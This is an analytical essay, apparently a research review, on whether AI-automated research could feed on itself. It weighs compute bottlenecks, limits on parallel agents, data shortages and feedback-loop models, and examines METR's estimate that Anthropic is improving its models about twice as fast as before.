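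If ρ were −0.4, the formula would predict that labs' spending on labour relative to compute had risen about 60-fold, because cheap, abundant compute would have lost most of its value relative to scarce researchers. A field that once split its spending equally between the two would now spend 98% on people, or 89% if ρ were −0.2. In fact, compute takes about two-thirds of the money. On this evidence, ρ for raw compute is probably near or above zero, in line with Whitfill and Wu's first estimate.

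The objection about near-frontier experiments applies here as well. The number of experiments a lab can run near the scale of the largest models has not grown 100 million-fold, and it may not have grown at all. A lab that must keep buying more chips just to run the same number of useful experiments will keep spending heavily on compute, even if labour and experiments are strong complements. So the history rules out one simple version of the compute bottleneck, but not the more plausible version in which useful experiments must be near the frontier.

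A thought experiment also counts against that version. If a lab had OpenAI's chips, but its employees thought a tenth as fast and its best researcher was only as good as OpenAI's median one, most people would expect it to make much slower progress than OpenAI. If labour matters that much below today's level, it would be odd if adding more stopped helping just above that level. A defender of the bottleneck view can reply that the slow lab would have more chips than it could use, whereas researchers at real labs keep asking for more chips. Those requests suggest that experiments already limit progress to some degree, but we would equally expect them at ρ = 0, where more of either input always helps.

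### How many agents can work at once

Even with enough chips for every experiment, a lab cannot divide its research without limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, begins by contrasting research with ordinary production. A company can make at least twice as many cars by doubling its factories, but if a lab doubles its researchers, they may make the same discovery twice, which is worth little more than making it once.

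Models of AI progress usually allow for diminishing returns to extra researchers but don't limit how many can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill point out that, with enough researchers, such a model absurdly predicts unlimited progress in five minutes. Trammell proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment or the means of dividing, coordinating and combining their work. He calls these means parallelization technology. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is one example.

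Time is one limit, because some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones and each training run is a long sequence of steps. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 60 thinking and programming and 40 waiting for training runs that have to follow one another. Agents that do the thinking and programming ten times faster would shorten the project to 46 days. Infinitely fast agents would shorten it to 40, so this project can go at most 2.5 times faster. More chips would let the lab run more projects side by side, but only faster chips or shorter experiments would reduce the 40 days. This limit matters most if important discoveries build on one another.

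The other limit is coordination. A million agents are useful only if they pursue different ideas, learn from one another's results and combine them. Trammell compares copies of one model, which share the same biases, to a hundred Einsteins, who might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein with one Bohr. He expects labs to eventually make their agents more varied, because a model is far easier to alter than a human brain.

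AI researchers also have advantages over human ones, since they can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell therefore thinks switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-off rise in the number who can work together. After that, progress would depend on how quickly the lab can keep raising this limit, which also determines whether research can keep accelerating.

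Nobody has measured how many agents can work on a problem before they begin to repeat one another's work. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed period to work on a well-defined problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, the small language model used in the speedrun contest. Researchers could then see at what group size the repetition begins, and how far better coordination software raises that size. The fixed period matters because over a longer one the easy improvements run out, and the falling returns could look like a coordination problem.

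### Whether labs will run short of data

Labs need data as well as chips and labour. To teach a model a new skill, a lab needs examples of it or a training environment, a simulated task that automatically scores the model's attempts. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers. Some people guess that the companies also use about 20% of their compute to generate data. If that share applied to the roughly $8 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2025, OpenAI would have spent about $1.6 billion generating data.

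For mathematics and much of programming, a lab can have a model write problems, check the answers automatically and keep the good ones. Training for other skills depends on people. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for frontier labs, told Transformer that a shortage of human expertise severely limits the work. To train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, for instance, his company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, who are in limited supply. If a set of environments takes 2,000 hours of such work and only 50 people in the world can do it, they need a full working week, however many AI agents the lab runs.

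Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, thinks a lack of data will slow even the automation of AI research. People learn from experience how to design experiments, judge research directions and run huge computing clusters, and much of that experience is not written down. He argues that recording experts at work would take months, and that the first attempt to learn from the recordings would probably fail. He expects such delays to lengthen an AI takeoff by several years.

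Davidson expects AI to get round the shortage by learning from less data. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, so algorithms far more efficient than today's must be possible. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that most past progress in algorithms has reduced how much data a model needs, which supports his view. But a lab would first have to discover a much better learning algorithm, and Reed thinks automated researchers will be weakest at finding new paradigms. The shortage is probably milder in AI research than in most fields, because a lab's own staff are the experts and its experiments produce measurable results. It is more serious for research taste, because a lab may need months to learn whether it chose a good direction.

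### Agents and experiments compete for the same chips

The production function treats labour and experiment compute as separate inputs, but a lab that relies on AI labour draws both from the same stock of chips. An exchange in the comments under an essay in Inference Magazine describes the extreme case, in which a lab that used all its compute to think of experiments would have none left to run them.

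Suppose agents do all of a lab's research work. If every R&D chip ran agents, they would supply ten times today's labour, and if every chip ran experiments, the lab could do as many as it does now. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, the lab's output compared with today's would be:

| Share of chips running agents | Labour | Experiment compute | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 33% | 3.3 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
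| 50% | 5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The lab works fastest when it gives the agents about a third of its chips, but even then it works only 1.3 times as fast as today, although its chips could supply ten times the labour. If it gave the agents 90% of the chips, it would have nine times the labour but less than half the output.

If agents come to need only a tenth as much compute for the same work, the best share of compute to give them falls from a third to about a fifth, because the lab can get plenty of labour from fewer chips and gains more by using the rest for experiments. With Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of σ, the best share would be about 97% even before that change, and would rise further as agents needed less compute. The trend in the share of R&D compute that labs give to agents would therefore be good evidence about σ, if labs published it. *Efficiency vs Capability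 in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that experiments could hold back progress but leaves the division of compute among its uses to future research.

OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents, which gives a rough idea of what the agents are worth. If compute has a weight of two-thirds and ρ is 0, losing 30% of it would cut a team's output by about 21%. Researchers who think this trade is only just worth making must believe that the agents raise their output by about 27%, or 20% if compute and labour have equal weights. This is an opinion about small teams, but it suggests a much smaller effect than a count of the agents' hours would.

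The competition for chips also makes a large research budget hard to interpret. A lab may spend billions on R&D compute because it has found a way to turn chips into fast progress, or because each improvement now takes many expensive experiments, and its accounts would look much the same either way. In 2025, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew about 1.6-fold, which bought about 2.4 times as many operations because chips give roughly 49% more performance per dollar each year. If its largest training run had grown fourfold, in line with the trend since 2010 that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the number of experiments it could afford at a given fraction of that run's size would have fallen by 40%. But GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, so that number probably rose. METR has found no evident bottleneck at Anthropic so far either.

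### Testing the trade-off directly

Ho and Whitfill want experiments that give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many improvements they find. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both labour and compute, and mention two cheaper options. A lab could run the experiment with AI agents instead of human teams, or ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

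The survey would help to estimate α but would be little use for estimating ρ. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers would multiply output by 1.47 if σ were 2.58, by 1.40 if ρ were −0.2, and by 1.38 if ρ were −0.4. No manager could guess accurately enough to distinguish between these cases, but a trial with agents could distinguish them because it can vary labour far more. A team with a hundred times the labour and no extra chips would produce 35 times the output in the first case, 6 times in the second and about 4 times in the third. Only a lab with a great deal of compute could run such a trial at frontier scale, and it would have to take the chips from its own research.

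## Whether faster research would feed on itself

Forecasts of superintelligence within a few years often depend on a software feedback loop. Better AI finds better algorithms, which give better AI, even with the same number of chips. This requires more than a one-time speedup, such as AI doubling the pace of a lab's research. Each discovery uses up some of the easier ideas, so the loop speeds up only if AI's contribution to research grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding improvements.

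### A simple model of the loop

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a lab can reach the same capability with half the training compute. Economists commonly model its growth like this:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort. The exponent λ, normally between 0 and 1, allows for duplicated work. At λ = 0.5, a lab needs four times the effort to progress twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, a lab whose algorithms have become four times as efficient progresses half as fast with the same effort.

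While people do the research, R depends on hiring, and progress slows unless the workforce keeps growing. If AI does all the research, R grows with A, because better algorithms let the same chips supply more or better AI labour. In the simplest case R is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is less than β.

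At λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, the difference is 0.2. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15, and the next doubling takes 0.87 of the time of the last. With the two values swapped, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

| λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a 1,024-fold gain) |
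|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| −0.2 | 6.9 months | 21 months | 10.1 years |

In the first row, the formula predicts infinite efficiency after about 46 months, so it must stop applying before then. In the last row, progress never ends but steadily slows.

Past growth gives the ratio of λ to β, though neither can be observed directly. When algorithms improve at a steady rate, growing effort must offset growing difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. If efficiency and effort both triple each year, the ratio is 1 and the loop is on the borderline of accelerating. If effort only doubles while efficiency triples, the ratio is about 1.6, which favours acceleration.

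*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the central estimate of this ratio at 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimated a range of 1 to 4 from several areas of software, but it measured research effort by the number of human researchers. If experiment compute was also growing, leaving it out makes each researcher look more productive than they were.

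The assumption that R grows in proportion to A also overstates R's growth if experiments need chips. If labour has a weight of about a third in research and experiment compute stays fixed, doubling AI labour raises R by only about 26%. Progress would then speed up only if λ/β exceeded 3, rather than 1.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues replace the assumption about R with a chain of effects that researchers could measure separately. For each link they ask by what percentage one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. They multiply these elasticities along each path and add up the paths:

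- Better algorithms directly make the next improvement easier or harder to find.
- Better algorithms produce more capable models, which do more research and find better algorithms. This is the core loop.
- More efficient ways of running models let the same chips supply more AI labour.
- More capable models earn more money, which buys chips and data.

With chips fixed, only the first three apply. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if a 1% gain in efficiency makes the lab discover improvements more than 1% faster. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it for anything from AI-assisted coding to full automation. In this model, even full automation would not guarantee acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could rise fast enough to prevent it. This conflicts with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine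 able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

Their estimate covers the core loop and multiplies three numbers. The first is the return to research, the ratio λ/β above. They set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The second, which nobody has measured well, is how much research effort rises with each ECI point. The third is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. They assume that doubling efficiency helps a model as much as doubling its training compute, which gives 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency, or about 4.5 points for each doubling.

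For the product to exceed 1, each ECI point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early studies found no clear productivity gain from AI at the start of that period, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point. The loop therefore had a strength of about 0.56, below the 1 needed to sustain itself. Research effort would have had to rise nearly 12-fold over those 16 points to reach that threshold.

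Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from staff assessing their own productivity. It also measures gains for individual researchers, which raise total research effort by less when experiments need chips as well as labour. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort, making every researcher four times as productive raises effort by about 60%, or 3% per ECI point.

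However, an average over 16 points hides any recent change. If the first eight points raised output by only a fifth, the last eight must have raised it 3.3-fold to reach the same total, which is 15% a point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think AI's contribution per point is increasing. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of AI research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview's choices beat those of human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

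They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. The evidence that it is getting stronger is better, because several measures show AI becoming more useful in research, while the estimate of the loop's current strength depends on one doubtful survey figure. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) describes the effect of capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship in the model, and doesn't rule out a substantial acceleration.

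The one experiment Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests that more AI labour would contribute only weakly to a feedback loop. In METR's trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. If research at labs follows the same pattern, running more copies of a model would soon stop helping, and only more capable models would keep the loop going.

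### Why Naam finds a much larger shortfall

By the estimate above, the loop would need to be 1.8 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam calculates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger. He argues that improving AI brings diminishing returns at every step, and that full automation would not remove them.

Naam relies heavily on OpenAI's records of real research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Their 80% time horizon on this work was about 15 minutes, compared with the roughly 4 hours he derives for GPT-5.6 Sol from its ECI score. He also cites Anthropic's figures, in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of R&D tasks but completes none autonomously.

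The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues gives a similar shortfall if we count only labour's share of research. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold uplift in individual productivity over 16 ECI points leaves the loop 5.3 times too weak, and a twofold uplift leaves it 10.7 times too weak. Naam did not derive his range this way, but the match suggests that the two results may differ mainly in how much they assume a more productive researcher adds to research.

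Naam argues in a follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, that running agents in parallel helps them solve many problems sooner but helps much less with harder ones. *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that adding agents and compute brings more loss and repetition. In the simple model, both objections mean a lower λ. Past estimates of λ/β are for human researchers, so they would be too high if agents duplicate one another's work more than people do. For example, at β = 0.6, a fall in λ from 0.8 to 0.4 would turn an accelerating loop into a fading one.

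Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also estimated a model of the loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. On the other side of the debate, it cites METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If METR is right, AI already speeds up research noticeably, but a lab that accelerates while buying more chips can still slow down once it stops buying them.

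Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, replies more directly that AI research resembles the mathematics that models have suddenly become very good at. In 2023 they could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 OpenAI reported an AI-generated proof for a Millennium Prize problem. Patel thinks persistent agents could also find a great many overlooked improvements in AI.

Naam accepts that AI will become superhuman in fields where a computer can check every answer, so whether he or Patel is right depends on how much of AI research a computer can check. Patel's comparison is convincing for code that a lab can test within hours, but much less so for choosing research directions.

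The loop depends on the total gain in research, with or without human help, so Naam's evidence on unaided success is also less informative about the loop than it seems. An agent that needs a person to correct it every 15 minutes completes little on its own, but it can still save that person most of a day's work. The short horizon does show that people remain necessary, which limits how far R can grow with A.

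### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The strength of the loop also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and estimates vary widely. The most commonly used figure is about 3 times a year, meaning that each year a lab needs a third as much training compute as the year before to reach the same capability. This figure is based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only initial training. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year. Other analysts have suggested about 6 times, or 16 to 60 times.

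A faster rate means a higher return to research, which lowers the threshold for the loop. The next table repeats the calculation above for each estimate, still assuming that research inputs triple every year.

| Algorithmic progress a year | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 9.4% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7.3% |
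| 16 times | 2.5 | 6.1% |
| 60 times | 3.7 | 4.1% |

With the central estimate of 9% per point, the loop is well below the self-sustaining threshold at 3 times a year, close to it at 6 and above it at 10. So a forecaster who believed the higher estimates could conclude that the loop is already self-sustaining.

That would be premature, because research inputs may also have grown faster. The higher estimates mostly include recent years, when labs were giving much more compute to research agents. OpenAI said in July 2026 that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency and research inputs both grew tenfold a year, the return to research would be 1 again, and the threshold would go back to 15%.

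Growth in training compute also makes the estimates less certain, because nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers measure how much capability has risen, subtract what they think extra training compute contributed, and credit the rest to better algorithms. With the slope of 6.5 ECI points, the frontier's recent pace of about 15 points a year corresponds to a tenfold annual increase in training compute and algorithmic efficiency combined. Algorithms therefore improved 2.5-fold if training compute grew fourfold, and tenfold if it did not grow at all. Outsiders have had poor data on the training compute of frontier models since 2024, so the capability scores are consistent with either figure.

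Algorithms could not improve 16- to 60-fold a year at the frontier in either case. Estimates that high more plausibly describe how fast small new models catch up with large older ones, and some of those gains may come from compute that the calculation leaves out. For instance, a lab might use 50 units of compute to train a large model, have it write training data, and then use 5 units to train a small model on that data. If older methods needed 40 units to match the small model, the small model would look eight times as efficient to train, even though the lab used 55 units in total. A lab with a fixed stock of chips could not keep repeating this with ever larger models.

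Critics cited in *Iron Makes Iron* say Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. If so, more compute could explain much of the models' improvement that others attribute to AI-assisted research.

More compute can also make algorithms more useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained models with older designs to measure how much individual innovations contributed to efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. The other changes improved efficiency by a factor of only about 2.6 over 11 years, or 9% a year. If most improvements continue to need larger training runs, algorithmic progress could slow sharply once the number of chips stops growing.

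However, labs may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because those were the ones they looked for. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a lab with growing compute has little reason to develop methods for small runs, and that a lab with a fixed supply would look for different methods. So the 9% is probably too pessimistic a forecast of what automated researchers could achieve on fixed chips, although 3 times a year may well be too optimistic.

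### Gains in capability and gains in efficiency

In the simple model, enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI objects to this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He notes that if this were true, some number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

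Tadepalli therefore divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on those tasks. Better quality on a task that AI can already do counts as efficiency. He finds that a self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve fast enough, and that faster progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

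If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, the tasks that still need people limit research output. Tadepalli's central estimate of how easily one task can stand in for another implies that, even with unlimited AI labour, automating half of the tasks could raise output at most 5.9-fold, and automating 90% at most about 370-fold. If only capability improves, AI can take on more tasks, but the lab has to spread the same chips over all of them, so the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

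For each kind of progress, he calculates a return, the number of doublings the lab gets from each doubling of its cumulative research effort. Both returns must exceed 1. He estimates that efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, based mainly on the fall in the computation models need to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science. Staff at frontier labs grew about 2.4-fold a year, which gives a return of 1.07 for efficiency.

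Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, assuming that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Given the task lengths in METR's set, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. After he removes the part of the horizon's growth that came from extra compute, the return is 3.45. METR chose its tasks for testing models, so they may not reflect the mix of long and short tasks in a lab. But even at the low end of his range, where each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work, the return would be about 1.4.

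Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence. Acceleration was self-sustaining in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too weak to estimate that probability. His more reliable result is that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. Acceleration was self-sustaining in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

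The efficiency return of 1.07 is probably too high, because Tadepalli measures research inputs by staff alone. If labs' total research inputs tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the same efficiency growth would give a return of 0.84, and the feedback would fade. Tadepalli's model also leaves out experiment compute, which could limit research even if both returns were above 1.

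In other respects his model may underestimate how much research would speed up. In it, AI research never becomes fully automated. The model also treats an AI with far better research taste than any person as only a cheaper way to do an existing task, which leaves out one of the main reasons to expect a very fast acceleration.

### Temporary speed-ups and the limits on growth

A large increase in AI labour can speed up research for a while without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose agents multiply a lab's research effort by ten and it then stays at that level. With λ and β both at 0.6, the pace of progress immediately quadruples. It then slows as ideas get harder to find, returning to its original rate by the time algorithms are ten times as efficient. If the lab's algorithms were becoming 3 times as efficient each year before the increase, this tenfold gain takes about 14 months,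 instead of 25 at the original pace.

In the first few months, a one-time speedup in research would look much like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. A forecaster can tell the two apart only by checking whether research keeps getting faster with each new generation of models after the lab's other inputs stop growing.

Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind because AI will help with some parts of training more than others. If two parts each use half of the training compute, and AI cuts what one of them needs by a factor of 100, the total only falls by about half. Further work on that part saves almost nothing until the other one improves too. Some parts also have little room to improve. If a program uses chips at 50% of their peak speed, research can make it at most twice as fast on the same hardware.

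A lab with a fixed number of chips also loses the progress that comes from buying more. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that extra compute and better software have each provided half of recent AI progress. On that assumption, software would have to improve twice as fast as before to maintain the overall pace.

Each pass through the loop takes time as well, because a lab has to train a new model before the model can help with research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capability cannot become infinite by a finite date unless the time per pass rapidly approaches zero. In the example where each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, the thirtieth doubling would take about three days, which is too short for a training run of several weeks.

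Progress can still be very fast with a fixed generation time. If each generation takes three months and the first doubles efficiency, the second quadruples it and the third raises it eightfold, then efficiency grows 64-fold in nine months. This growth is faster than exponential, but efficiency never becomes infinite.

Nobody knows how much more efficient algorithms could become on today's chips, but human learning gives a rough sense of what is possible. If a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in 30 years. At 40% utilization, the middle estimate for GPT-4.5's final training run is nearly 3 × 10^26 operations, about 280 times as many. Closing that gap would take about eight doublings of algorithmic efficiency, which the accelerating loop in the first table would complete in a little over two and a half years. The comparison is very uncertain, because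 estimates of the brain's computation vary enormously and evolution had already shaped the brain before any learning began. Algorithms might also become more efficient than the brain, so they could improve by more than this.

An acceleration could also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to speed up first in areas such as programming and mathematics, where computers can check the results. If those skills are enough to keep improving algorithms, the loop could continue while AI makes much slower progress at work that is harder to judge. A lab might then have extraordinary AI programmers without superintelligence. But a narrow system could also speed up progress everywhere else by discovering a much better way for models to learn.

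In practice, labs will keep buying chips, so extra spending might make up for a loop that is too weak by itself. With a core loop strength of 0.56, progress would still accelerate if the paths through revenue, chips and data added more than 0.44. These paths are slower because labs have to raise money and build data centres, which can also meet political opposition. Local resistance stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

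## Checking the estimate against the pace measured inside labs

If AI already speeds up AI research, a lab that uses it heavily should be improving its models faster than it used to. METR looked for such a change at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. This approach is more direct than estimating from chips and agent-hours because it starts from the models' results. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

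### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They did the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

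Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, records of code written and spending on agents, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic declined to provide data in a few cases. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and had no access to them. METR's figures for those models therefore come from Anthropic's own tests.

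### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR's main measurement compares how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On METR's chart, the later trend rises by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before.

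Anthropic had already published a lower figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the system card for Anthropic's model Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7, and that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. METR calls these three models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

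The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small in points. If the earlier slope was 15 points a year, a lab going 1.7 times as fast gains about 26 points a year, and one going 1.9 times as fast gains about 29. So the new models needed to score only about three points above the line through the public ones by the end of the year.

The unreleased models matter more as evidence of whether Anthropic's progress has sped up or only jumped once. Without them, a single jump looks more likely. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, equal to about five months of progress at the old pace, but Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, scored only 1 point above it. The high scores of the three unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible, though they do not rule out a jump as part of the explanation.

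dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, tried combining the two. With a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a new slope, the slope after the jump is 1.63 times the earlier one. If the new slope starts ten weeks after Anthropic's staff got an early version of the model, allowing time for it to affect their research, the figure is 1.69. Both versions still include a substantial acceleration, but they lower the pace that a forecaster should carry forward. A jump adds to the lab's level once, whereas a steeper slope adds more every year.

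dprkay made these charts with an AI model and did not have METR's underlying data. They are useful mainly because a reader can see how much depends on the shape one chooses before fitting the line. Epoch AI faced the same problem when it tested for acceleration across the industry, and compared several shapes, including a single straight line, a line with one break, and curves that steepen continuously. A line with one break implies that Anthropic now progresses at a constant, faster pace. A curve implies that the pace is still rising. Over a single year, with a handful of models and large errors on each score, the two look much alike.

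### How far the estimate could move

The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR analysed the data in other ways, such as by changing its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. A reader who relies on the interval alone will therefore be too confident that the acceleration is at least 1.5.

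The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do, which would make the comparison with their models misleading. Only the first explanation would undermine the figure of 1.9. Bot Mutiny does not report that METR prefers either one.

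Most of the METR staff on the project settled on a factor of about two for well-specified tasks, after considering the redacted evidence as well as the AECI. They said 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. That range is the judgement of a team whose members disagreed, and it has no statistical confidence level. It is still the better range to use in a forecast because, unlike the narrower interval, it allows for the choice of method.

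METR's summary also lists reasons its estimate might be too high or too low. These reasons appear in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* on uncutnews.ch, which reprinted a translation of the report.

| The true acceleration may be higher because | The true acceleration may be lower because |
|---|---|
| some growth rates have recently risen further | causes other than AI contributed to Anthropic's research |
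| AI is taking over more research tasks, which could speed up progress again | the AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check |
| the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' effects in the real world | Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow |

The slow start matters because the ratio depends on Anthropic's earlier pace as well as its current one. If a normal pace before October 2025 would have been 18 points a year instead of 15, the current pace of 29 points would be an acceleration of 1.6 times. Months earlier, Benjamin Todd similarly suggested that Mythos Preview might only show Anthropic catching up after a period of lagging on Epoch's index.

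### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster than before, which could have explained the speed-up. Compute kept growing, but growth at an unchanged rate adds the same number of points each year and cannot make the slope steeper. When Todd first discussed Mythos Preview, he gave an unusually large training run as one of the main alternatives to a real acceleration, because the model cost about five times as much to use. METR's finding makes that explanation much weaker for the year as a whole.

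METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, the acceleration is 0.9, so with only AI's contribution Anthropic would be going 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, times as fast as before. METR is more confident in the weaker claim that AI caused a majority of the acceleration, so a cautious reader might use 50%.

| Overall acceleration | Pace if AI caused 50% of it | Pace if AI caused 80% of it |
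|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3.0 | 2.00 | 2.60 |

The figure of 1.7 combines numbers from two periods. The slope of 1.9 is an average over the year from October 2025 to October 2026, but the 80% is for the end of that year, and METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. So AI's average contribution over the year was probably lower than 1.7, and its contribution in October 2026 may have been higher.

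Hiring is one of the other causes, and one researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor. To estimate its effect roughly, suppose that half of normal progress comes from better software and half from more compute, that labour and experiment compute have equal weights in research, and that Anthropic has twice as many researchers as it would have had on its earlier growth trend. Software then improves √2, or 1.41, times as fast, and overall progress is 1.2 times as fast. This increase is a little over a fifth of the acceleration METR measured, close to the share METR attributes to everything except AI. For hiring to explain all of the acceleration, Anthropic would need about eight times as many researchers as on the earlier trend.

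Another possible cause is a change in training methods. In a November 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the frontier on Epoch's public index began advancing about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. Labs train these models with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The speedup was almost entirely due to OpenAI. Anthropic's trend also became about twice as steep, but not until late 2025. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did.

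This is a serious alternative because it explains why each company sped up only once. OpenAI's staff also use coding agents heavily. If such agents doubled the pace of research, OpenAI should have sped up a second time, and its models should be improving about four times as fast as in early 2024. nostalgebraist sees no sign of this.

Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports the main reply, that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but cannot explain why it has lasted. The OpenAI case weakens that reply, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted and began before coding agents were good enough to have caused it. A new training method can evidently keep a lab progressing faster for more than a year.

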